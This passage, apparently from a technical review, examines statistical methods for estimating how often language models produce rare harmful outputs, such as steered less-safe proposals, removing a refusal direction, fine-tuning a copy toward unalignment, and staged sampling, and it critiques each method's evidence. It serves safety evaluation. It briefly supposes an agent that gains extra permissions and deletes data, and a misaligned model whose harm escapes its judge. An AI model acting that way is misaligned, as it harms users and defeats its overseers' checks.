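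Angell and colleagues say their method matches the reference values with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, meaning 1,000 or 500 weighted samples instead of 10,000 plain ones. But when P is 0.0001, estimates from 10,000 plain samples have a relative error of 100%, so matching them is weak evidence of precision. If 500 weighted samples are exactly as precise, then χ² for the proposal is about 500, and a relative error of 10% would take about 50,000 weighted samples. That is a twentieth of the million that plain sampling needs, but still many more than the few hundred that a well-proportioned proposal would need.

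The saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in samples. Both models have to score each answer up to the switch point, and the search for settings also takes computation. Harmful answers also tend to be much longer than refusals, which often end after a sentence or two.

To test the choice of settings, Angell and colleagues varied the steering strength and measured the mean squared error of 500-sample estimates against the reference values. The tuned proposal had the lowest error on all five models. This supports the cross-entropy search, but mainly for requests that often get harmful answers. An estimate that is 10% off at P = 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0025. Estimating 0 when P = 0.0001 gives a squared error of only 0.00000001, so missing the harmful answers entirely on requests that rarely get them would hardly affect the average.

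### How much the reference values can confirm

With 10,000 plain samples, one expects a single hit when P is 0.0001. Exact 95% confidence intervals show how little a few hits establish.

| Hits in 10,000 samples | Reference value | 95% confidence interval for P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 to 0.00056 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 to 0.00088 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 to 0.012 |

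Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise and illustrate it with the reference value of 0.001. They print the interval as 0.00048 to 0.00018, but the upper end should be 0.0018.

The comparison also left out every request for which the reference sample contained no harmful answer. Judging by the repeated-sampling counts, this removed about 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and 228 for Phi-4. The exclusion can make accurate estimates look too low. A request with P = 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples and so being kept. Its reference value is then at least 0.0001, so a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low. The exclusion can also hide estimates that are too high. If importance sampling gives 0.001 and the 10,000 plain samples contain no harmful answer, the estimate is almost certainly too high, because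 the chance of that result at a rate of 0.001 is about 1 in 22,000. The comparison drops such cases even though they are strong evidence against the method.

Some of the published estimates are far too small to check by plain sampling. For one request about demeaning a person because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would take an average of 200 billion samples to produce one harmful answer. Such a small estimate means that the target model would almost never write the harmful answers that the proposal found, but it doesn't rule out other harmful answers that the proposal missed.

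A single estimate does give a lower bound on P. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased, nonnegative estimate exceeds 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower confidence bound, however bad the proposal. No similar rule gives an upper bound, which requires plain samples and the rule of three.

The judge's errors affect the two methods differently. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000. Plain sampling then reports about 0.0001 even for a model that never complies. With importance sampling, if the proposal refuses half the time, each refusal has a weight of about 2, because the target model nearly always refuses. A run of 500 samples has about a 2.5% chance of including a wrongly flagged refusal, which would add 0.004 to the estimate. Most runs include none, so the importance-sampling estimate is lower than the reference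 value because it contains fewer of the judge's mistakes. This makes a disagreement between the two methods hard to interpret at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues list the judge among the method's limitations, and add that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge fails to recognise.

### Extrapolating from a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, published in May 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't use importance weights. It creates a series of models between the less safe version and the original, measures how often each complies with a harmful request, and extrapolates the trend to estimate the original's rate.

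The intermediate models come from averaging the logits of the two versions at every token:

logits(β) = (1 − β) · logits of the less safe version + β · logits of the original.

At β = 1 this is the original model. The idea is related to earlier work by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire extrapolated the logits beyond one of the two models instead of interpolating between them, which made rare harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common in a small Llama model partly trained on bad medical advice.

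Averaging logits multiplies powers of the probabilities, so a token's probability under the mixed model is proportional to p^β · u^(1−β), where p is its probability under the original model and u is its probability under the less safe version. Suppose the first token alone decides whether the model complies, and has only two possible values. Then the log odds of complying are exactly linear in β. If the less safe version complies 90% of the time and the original one time in 100,000, the model at β = 0.5 complies about 0.9% of the time. When the compliance rate is small, it nearly equals the odds, so its logarithm is also approximately linear in β. Real answers depend on many tokens, so linearity isn't guaranteed, but the developers observed an approximately linear relationship wherever compliance was below 50%.

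The procedure starts near the original model and moves towards the less safe one in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers per step, until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers per step, until none comply. A line fitted to the logarithms of the measured rates gives the prediction at β = 1.

They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using a version without the refusal direction as the less safe model and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. They kept the requests that the original model never complied with in 100 tries, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and those it never did. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random one from the second. Extrapolation matched plain sampling's score with up to 30 times fewer answers,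 and it also beat importance sampling.

AUROC measures only ranking. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the predicted probabilities are accurate. Ranking is also a hard test for plain sampling at small budgets, because all requests without a hit are tied at zero. The two groups also overlap, so two requests with identical risk can count as different. For example, a request with P = 0.00001 has a 63% chance of landing in the first group and otherwise lands in the second.

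The comparison with importance sampling is limited because the sampler used the less safe version as its proposal without tuning the steering strength, mixing, or switching back to the original model. The weights therefore covered entire answers. Angell and colleagues had found that these choices largely determine the error. The experiment shows that extrapolation ranks requests better than an untuned importance sampler, but not how it compares with a tuned one. For the same reason, the 30-fold saving can't be compared with the earlier 10- to 20-fold saving.

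Extrapolation has a bias that more samples don't remove. With 100 answers per step, the lowest measurable rate is around 1%, so the measured part of the line runs from 50% to 1%, or 1.7 powers of ten. If P is 0.00001, the line has to extend another three powers of ten. A slope that is 10% too shallow then makes the estimate twice the true value, even if the trend is straight.

One commenter pointed out that the trend bends if the less safe model fails in a different way from the original. In their example, the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Moving along the path makes only "numbskull" more common, so the line points to one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling from the less safe version would usually give about the same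 wrong answer because it would hardly ever draw a "buffoon", although enough samples would in principle correct the error.

Extrapolation has the practical advantage of requiring only counts of failures, not the probability of any answer. It therefore works on any test that a model passes or fails, including a long conversation with an automated attacker.

### Training a proposal without seeing the event

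Steering and the cross-entropy search both depend on examples of the behaviour, and there may be none when its probability is one in a billion. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the proposal using a signal that is informative even when the event never occurs. They fine-tune a copy of the target model with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. Because the proposal is a full language model, it can change its behaviour differently after every opening.

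The signal, called a surrogate, is separate from the definition of the event. If the event is that a certain token appears in the text, the surrogate S(x) is the log-probability that the proposal gives this token, averaged over positions in the text. It can be computed for every sampled text, whether or not the token appears, and its gradient shows how to make the token more likely.

Following the surrogate alone would soon produce a proposal that reaches the event by a few unnatural routes. A penalty R(x) holds the proposal close to the target model:

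R(x) = Σ KL(g(· | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) ‖ p(· | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)), summed over the positions t.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the added weights to increase the average of S(x) − λ · R(x).
3. Compute the effective sample size of the batch as a fraction of its size. Raise λ if the fraction is below a target, and lower it if the fraction is above.

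The target starts at 0.5% of the whole batch. Once a tenth of the texts are hits, it becomes 10% of the hits alone. After 300 rounds, Yang and colleagues freeze the proposal, draw fresh texts and compute the ordinary weighted estimate. Using fresh texts makes the estimate unbiased however the training went, provided the proposal can produce every hit that the target model can.

The penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from D, which determines the necessary sample size. Yang and colleagues chose this direction because it averages over texts that the proposal produces often, so they can estimate it fairly well from a batch of 128. The chi-square divergence, which sets the variance, depends most on texts that the proposal rarely produces, and a batch usually contains none of them. In a comparison on one type of event, penalising chi-square instead of KL gave weights that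 spanned many more powers of ten. Applying the penalty only to hits also worked badly, since early batches have no hits and so no penalty.

None of this guarantees that the proposal covers the whole event. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size can be high even when the proposal misses part of the event, and that the penalty can't recover texts that the surrogate neglects. They therefore want a surrogate that favours everything in the event, even if it also favours much else. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate that rewards any delete command will produce many harmless attempts, which use up samples but get a score of zero. One that rewards only the most familiar way of gaining permissions could leave out part of the event.

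### Results with checkable probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most of these events, a given token appears within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Such events have reliable reference values down to about 10⁻⁹, computed from ordinary samples of the target model. For each sample, one adds up the token's probability at every position until it first appears, then averages these sums over all samples. The expected value of this average is exactly P. With 1,024,000 samples, its relative error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 and 1.32% for the rarest on Gemma-2.

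The accuracy standard was that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needs about 3/P samples to meet it, which gives a 95% chance of at least one hit. The table gives results for GPT-2. The first two rows are geometric means over ten events each, and the last column includes training.

| Event | P | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing time |
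|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| A rare token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order within 10 tokens | 0.0000013 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 0.0000037 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times slower |

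Training takes the same number of rounds for every event, so it isn't worthwhile for common ones. For ordered words, it began to save more work than it took when the event's probability was somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.00003. The any-order event is more probable than the ordered one but needs more samples, because the three words can come in six orders and a proposal that favours some orders gives large weights to the others.

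Gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,400 weighted samples on Gemma-2, four times as many as on GPT-2 at the same length. The method also worked for texts that a simple word-based classifier rated profane. At the strictest threshold, 64 weighted samples on GPT-2 were about as accurate as 35,000 plain ones, though the reference value at that threshold had a relative error of 15%.

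A factor of ten is a loose standard, and the published curves stop at a factor of about three. The errors also suggest that the weights vary more than they appear to in the training batches. If 30% of draws were hits and the effective sample size were really 10% of the number of hits, 128 samples would give a relative error of about 50%. But for GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of 15.

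For these events, the calculation behind the reference values is a stronger baseline than plain sampling. It uses ordinary samples and needs no training. Based on its reported errors, it would reach a 10% relative error with about 5,600 samples for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2, and 18,000 for the rarest on Gemma-2. Iterative unalignment uses 38,400 samples for training alone and has to train again for every token, whereas one set of ordinary samples covers the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues chose token events because their probabilities can be checked, and used them as stand-ins for events where this calculation isn't possible. The large savings apply to those events only if training works as well on them.

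The experiments show how much the cross-entropy method depends on finding hits. Yang and colleagues trained the same added weights with the classical, importance-weighted form of the method, using the surrogate to pick out promising texts. For tokens with probabilities of 0.000011 and 0.0000018, the resulting proposals each produced one hit in 64,000 draws. Yang and colleagues did not compare their own method with Angell and colleagues' method, which needs examples of the behaviour to build the steering direction and hits to tune the settings.

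They also did not test an event defined by a language-model judge. Such events would need a surrogate that only approximates the judge, and a small experiment indicates that this would increase the error. Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate related events. The error grew when other words also counted as hits, and when the event required further words besides "connect". For harmful answers, an obvious surrogate is the probability of a compliant opening, but it would neglect answers that begin with an apology and then comply.

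## 2024 to 2026: moving towards the event in stages

Methods that sample from a steered or fine-tuned proposal generate a whole answer, then correct it with one weight at the end. If that weight is negligible, most of the compute spent on the answer is wasted. Staged methods make a small correction at each of several intermediate points and shift compute towards whatever looks closer to the event. A probability of one in a million can then be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

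### Looking ahead from an unfinished text

Every unfinished text has some chance of ending in the target set Q if the target model completes it:

ψ*(x₁, …, x_t) = Pr[the finished text is in Q | x₁, …, x_t].

Before the first token this chance is P, and at the end it is 1 or 0. Someone who knew ψ* could choose each token with probability

p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁) · ψ*(x₁, …, x_t) / ψ*(x₁, …, x_t₋₁).

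These probabilities sum to one because the chance before a token is the average of the chances after it. When they are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate ψ* values cancel, so each text x in Q has probability p(x)/P, as in the ideal proposal.

As described earlier, a hidden Markov model can approximate this look-ahead for formats that a rule can check. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained neural networks to approximate it, which also works for events that only a classifier can recognise. They call the learned approximation ψ a twist. The method writes N texts in parallel, with ψ set to 1 before the first token:

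1. Extend each text by one token, choosing token v with probability proportional to p(v | …) · ψ(…, v).
2. Multiply the text's weight by the sum of p(v | …) · ψ(…, v) over all tokens v, divided by the previous ψ.
3. When the weights become uneven, draw N texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and give each the average weight.
4. At the end, divide each weight by the last ψ, and set it to zero if the text is outside Q.

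The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of P for any twist that is always positive. With a perfect twist, the first factor would equal P and every later factor would equal 1.

Even a rough twist can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, the event is certain after the decisive opening and has probability 0.0001 after any other. If the twist estimates these probabilities as 0.5 and 0.001, it is wrong by factors of 2 and 10, but it still raises the share of texts with the decisive opening from 1% to 83%. If all later steps were perfect, a 10% relative error would take about 18 samples, compared with about 9,800 for plain Monte Carlo.

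The estimate can go wrong if the twist undervalues part of the event. For example, if it scores apologies as if they never led to compliance, step 1 rarely produces apologies and step 3 deletes the few that remain. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is too low in most runs. Copying can also leave many of the final texts sharing a few openings, so N texts carry less information than N independent ones.

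### Random walks over whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use stages of a different kind. Each stage is a distribution over finished answers, and later stages lean further towards the event. They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and asked how often it writes a story that is very hard to read. Their measure was the automated readability index:

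4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and a score of 14 to a university student. Each story was a 100-token continuation of the same prompt, about a rhinoceros in a forest.

Let φ(x) be the score of story x. The tilted distribution is

p_b(x) = p(x) · exp(b · φ(x)) / Z(b).

A positive b favours hard texts, a negative b favours easy ones, and Z(b) makes the probabilities sum to one. MHIS used the same form for prompts in 2024. To sample from it, Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a method from chemistry:

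1. Cut the current story at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new story with probability min(1, exp(b · [φ(new) − φ(old)])). Otherwise keep the old one.

The model's probabilities cancel in the last step, because the model also wrote the candidate ending. With b = 1, the walk always accepts a harder story and accepts one that is two grades easier 14% of the time. The procedure needs only the model's completions, as long as the interface lets the user supply the beginning of an answer.

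The walks went through ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction, with 40,000 moves at each. Dorman and colleagues then pooled the stories with 200,000 ordinary samples and gave each story the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ a_j · exp(b_j · φ(x)) / Z(b_j), summed over the tilts j,

where a_j is the share of the pool drawn at tilt b_j. The unknown Z values come from the same stories, by solving one equation per tilt. This pooling is a version of Hesterberg's defensive mixture. The ordinary samples make up about 3% of the pool, so no weight can exceed about 35.

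For comparison, Dorman and colleagues spent the same number of tokens, roughly 400 million, on 4.1 million ordinary stories. They report that the tilted walks reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. Their charts support this, but they give no single figure for the gain, and its size is hard to establish. Where ordinary sampling produced no stories, they had to assume a probability to compute its error, using either half of the smallest value that ordinary sampling had measured or the new method's own estimate. Nothing independent confirms the estimates in that region.

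Dorman and colleagues report that when they halved the length of the walks, most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The change was often about half the width of the confidence interval, so the interval omits an error about as large as the one it includes. They also computed the intervals by resampling whole walks, and the reported totals imply only about ten walks in each direction. They discarded tilts at which the walks gave conflicting results, but this check can't detect a kind of story that every walk missed.

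The model sometimes wrote stories that kept repeating a syllable, such as one with a character called "Trurururu" whose name went on for dozens of tokens. These stories score as extremely hard to read, but the model gives them a high probability because each repetition makes the next more predictable. A walk that reached one rejected almost every move away from it, so Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15.

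The method works best when the score rises gradually towards the event. If a harmfulness score is zero for nearly every answer, a walk cannot use it to move towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother substitute score for such cases.

### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, needs neither a trained twist nor a tilted distribution. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. In the language-model version, the target model writes every token, and only the number of continuations given to each opening changes. The method starts with N empty texts of weight 1/N and repeats four steps at a series of checkpoints:

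1. The target model extends every text to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. A grouping rule sorts the unfinished texts, ideally by how likely they are to reach the event.
3. Each group that contains any texts gets an equal share of the N places.
4. Within each group, fill the places by drawing texts with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Each copy gets the group's total weight divided by its number of places.

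After the last stretch of writing, the estimate is the total weight of the texts in Q.

Suppose 1,000 texts reach the first checkpoint. Ten look promising and each have a 5% chance of ending in the event, while the other 990 have no chance. The promising group has a total weight of 0.01, which is split evenly across the 500 places it gets, so each place has a weight of 0.00002. About 25 of these 500 texts then end in the event, giving an estimate of 0.0005, which is correct if 1% of all openings are promising. Plain Monte Carlo would produce 0.5 hits on average from 1,000 samples.

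The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped. Take a text of weight q in a group with total weight W and m places. It wins each place with probability q/W, and each place carries a weight of W/m, so its copies have an expected total weight of

m · (q/W) · (W/m) = q.

The group's weight and number of places cancel, and extending a text with the target model doesn't change its average chance of reaching the event. The sum of weight times ψ* over all the texts therefore starts at P and still averages P at every checkpoint. At the end, this sum is the estimate. The rule may depend on anything observed so far, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one place.

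### What sets the variance

The grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N and fixed groups, it is about V/N, where

V = U₀ + Σ (π_b² / α_b) · H_b, summed over every group b at every checkpoint.

Here π_b is the probability that an ordinary text falls in group b, and α_b is the share of places the group gets. H_b measures how much the chance of reaching the event at the next checkpoint varies among texts that come from the group. U₀ is the variance of that chance at the first checkpoint. The sample-efficiency gain over plain Monte Carlo is P(1 − P)/V. In practice the groups depend on the sampled texts, so Liu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

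A good rule groups texts with similar prospects, which makes H_b small. It can't reduce U₀, because that variance arises before any copying. In the example with ten promising texts, the relative error is about 38%, compared with 141% for plain Monte Carlo, a gain of about 14. Even unlimited copying would not raise the gain much above 20, because the number of promising texts among the first 1,000 is random. If only one opening in 10,000 were promising, 90% of runs would have no promising texts to copy at the first checkpoint. Weighted Ensemble never changes the next-token probabilities, so unlike a steered model, it can't search for an opening that the target model hardly ever writes.

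Adding groups can increase V. If a rule splits off 1% of the texts into a group whose prospects are the same as the rest, that group still gets half the places, and the checkpoint's contribution to V nearly doubles. The best allocation gives each group a share proportional to π_b · √H_b, but H_b depends on the unknown ψ*.

Liu and colleagues tried two sources of information for the grouping, the judge's score and the model's internal activations. The judge can score an unfinished text, but early in a story there is little text to score, while the activations may already indicate how the text will continue. Their preferred version clusters texts with similar activations at the first checkpoints and then switches to the judge's score. Users without access to the activations can use the score at every checkpoint.

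### The comparison on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' less safe proposal. The first test used TinyStories-33M, with a classifier to recognise toxic stories. For a prompt about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, 1,048,576 plain samples gave a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method then used 14,336 samples per run, and the published results are averages over 40 runs.

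The comparison at that budget omits plain sampling, which has a standard deviation of √(P/n), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The table lists this value beside the reported results, in units of 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues give gains only for Weighted Ensemble, so the two gains for the other methods come from the same formula.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
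| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Less safe proposal | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best activation-based groups | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

Both proposal-based methods did worse than plain sampling, as did Weighted Ensemble with the judge's score alone. The best version, which used activations, needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, a modest reduction. A relative error of 10% would still take about 3.7 million samples instead of 8 million. Two other activation-based versions in the same comparison had gains of 2.02 and 1.01, and picking the best of several versions after seeing the results tends to overstate its gain.

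Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by the error of the 40-run average, which was 4.2% for the version with the highest gain, 1.0% for another version, 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for the less safe proposal. These differences are within the noise, and the 1.0% error is luck, because the average of 40 runs has a standard error of 26% of the reference value for the version with the highest gain, 55% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 47% for the less safe proposal. The reference value is itself uncertain. It is based on only 13 toxic stories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The published shares of runs that found nothing don't fit 40 runs either, but match 64 runs for the proposal-based methods and 34 for Weighted Ensemble.

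The two proposal-based methods usually found toxic stories. About 45% of their draws were toxic, and they returned zero in 11% to 13% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in 84% of runs at this budget. Their estimates still varied more than plain sampling's. This is the same pattern as with the lopsided proposal described earlier, where many draws land in the target set but a few rare ones with large weights determine the estimate. Effective sample size did not reveal the problem, as it was highest, at 4,085, for Weighted Ensemble with random groups, which had the largest spread of all.

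These proposals may still beat plain sampling in some cases. Liu and colleagues set up the rival methods themselves, and they tested on a small story model, which has no safety training for a less safe version to undo. The measured standard deviations are also uncertain, because with estimates this skewed, a single extreme run can change a standard deviation a lot.

### The comparison on harmful requests

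The second test used StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs per method. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B and cover three of the benchmark's six harm categories. The table shows the mean estimates and the spread between runs, in percent, along with the calculated spread for plain sampling.

| Category | Reference | Plain sampling (calculated spread) | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Less safe proposal | Weighted Ensemble with activations |
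|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | ± 0.50 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.23 ± 0.52 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 3.19 ± 0.76 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | ± 0.16 | 0 ± 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |

Weighted Ensemble came closest to the reference values, with errors of 14%, 16% and 26%. The average of five plain sampling runs would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. Weighted Ensemble's spread was clearly smaller than plain sampling's only on illegal goods, and a spread measured from five runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. None of these harmful answers is very rare, so there was little room to improve on plain sampling.

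The other two methods' errors are mostly too large to be noise, and low hit rates probably explain them. On disinformation, 2.3% of the less safe proposal's answers and 1.6% of twisted sequential Monte Carlo's were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target model's. A proposal is meant to produce the event more often than the target model does, so these baselines were badly set up for these requests, and the table doesn't show how a well-tuned proposal would compare. Weighted Ensemble has the practical advantage of needing no proposal, and Liu and colleagues report that it also took less time to run.

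### When the definition of the event changes

If a developer widens the definition of harm after a Weighted Ensemble run, the judge can rescore the same weighted texts. The new estimate is still unbiased because the proof holds for any grouping, including one designed for the old event.

Liu and colleagues tested this with toxic stories that continue the rhinoceros prompt. They first had every method target stories scoring at least 5, then lowered the threshold in stages to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 28.9 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the error of the mean estimate when each method reused its original samples.

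| Threshold | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Less safe proposal | Weighted Ensemble, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 7.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% to 14.4% |
| 4.5 | 16.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% to 5.5% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 36.1% | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| 3 | 60.9% | 58.1% | 1.2% to 14.1% |

At the lowest threshold, the proposal-based methods had captured only about 30% of the probability that the new definition added. Their samples were concentrated on the most toxic stories. Weighted Ensemble gives each score group the same number of places in its sample, so the sample also contains many mildly toxic stories.

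The errors in the table come from high variance and poor coverage, not bias. Liu and colleagues instead explain them with a theorem about the ideal proposal for the original event. That proposal gives zero probability to everything outside the event, so it can never produce the newly added texts, and reusing it gives a biased estimate. But nobody samples from the ideal proposal. A steered language model under pure sampling can still produce every text, so its weights remain valid for any event, including one chosen later.

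A defensive mixture guarantees coverage, but it would have helped little here. If 10% of the 14,336 samples had come from the target model, the expected number of newly added stories among them would have been only about 0.35. A proposal aimed at a range of scores from the start would work better.

Lowering a threshold is also an easy test for Weighted Ensemble, because the judge's score used to form the groups still correlates with the new event. If the new definition covered an unrelated kind of harm, the old groups might be no better than random ones, which did worse than plain sampling.

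### Staged sampling of prompts without access to probabilities

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the staged approach to random prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, requires only a model's responses to prompts, so it works on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. It resembles GA-AMLS, the splitting method described earlier, but moves among real prompts instead of activations.

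The first requirement is a distribution over prompts. RARETRAP builds one from a small open model, called the surrogate:

1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed random map to turn them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.

This construction doesn't ensure that neighbouring tokens fit together, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary questions. Its advantage is that small changes to the 200 numbers give nearby prompts, so a random walk can explore them.

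The main event is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing resources. RARETRAP estimates how often this happens using subset simulation, a technique that Au and Beck published in 2001 for estimating the risk of engineering failures. It sends 1,000 random prompts and sets a threshold at the length that the longest 10% of responses reach. Each of those 100 prompts then starts a random walk of nine moves, which rejects any move to a prompt whose response is below the threshold. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the procedure repeats with a higher threshold until at least 10% of the set reaches the event. The estimate is the share of the last set that reaches the event, multiplied by 0.1 for each completed stage.

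For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ · 0.335, or about 0.00034. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with that many responses would produce about one hit on average. The relative error would be about 17% if the prompts in each set were independent, but the real error is larger because prompts from the same walk are similar.

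All ten open-weight models that Eshra and colleagues tested sometimes produced such responses. With the same surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, the estimates ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. RARETRAP stops and reports the plain fraction when at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produce the event, which happened in 16 of 40 tests. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 0.013. In nearly all of its longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, leaving no visible answer. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts in the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that estimate describes the model and its filter together.

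Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in four settings, with five runs each. In all four, the average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. Their other results indicate errors of around a factor of two. A response that passes a longer length threshold also passes a shorter one, so the longer threshold can't have the higher probability. Yet the estimates for Nemotron-Nano-9B were 0.0093 for responses of at least 20,000 tokens and 0.015 for at least 100,000, and those for Qwen3-14B were 0.0039 for at least 20,000 tokens and 0.0076 for at least 32,768. Unless the random map changed between the two tests, these are estimation errors.

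Tied scores are another source of error. If many prompts give responses of the same length, more than 10% of the set may pass the threshold, but the method still multiplies the estimate by 0.1, which makes it too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the result. In one test with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and they reported no estimate.

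The estimates also depend heavily on the prompt distribution. Replacing one surrogate with another changed them by a factor of up to about 60. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens lowered the estimate from 0.01 to 0.0009. Changing the surrogate or prompt length changes the probability being estimated, so these differences don't mean that any of the estimates are wrong. Eshra and colleagues intend the estimates for comparing models under identical conditions, and caution against treating them as the rate at which users would see such responses.

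## 2025 to 2026: from one prompt to a deployed model

The 2026 estimates for harmful answers each describe a single prompt. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, so its overall risk also depends on how P varies among them. Jones, Tong and colleagues studied this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), before anyone had an efficient way to estimate P for harmful answers. They call P, the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour, the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it to define three risks for a model that receives n prompts.

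| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest P among the n prompts |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of prompts whose P exceeds a threshold |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each prompt once |

These risk measures can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 prompts has P = 0.00001, the worst-query risk is 0.00001 and no prompt exceeds a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

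### Extrapolating the largest probabilities

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss the riskiest prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky it will be from the riskiest prompts in the test. Let Q(n) be the value of P that one prompt in n exceeds. They convert each P to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises with P. They then assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes in the theory of extreme values. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a score then falls along a straight line:

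ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b, where ψ is the score of Q(n).

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have P above 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have P above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases take it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 has P above about 0.017.

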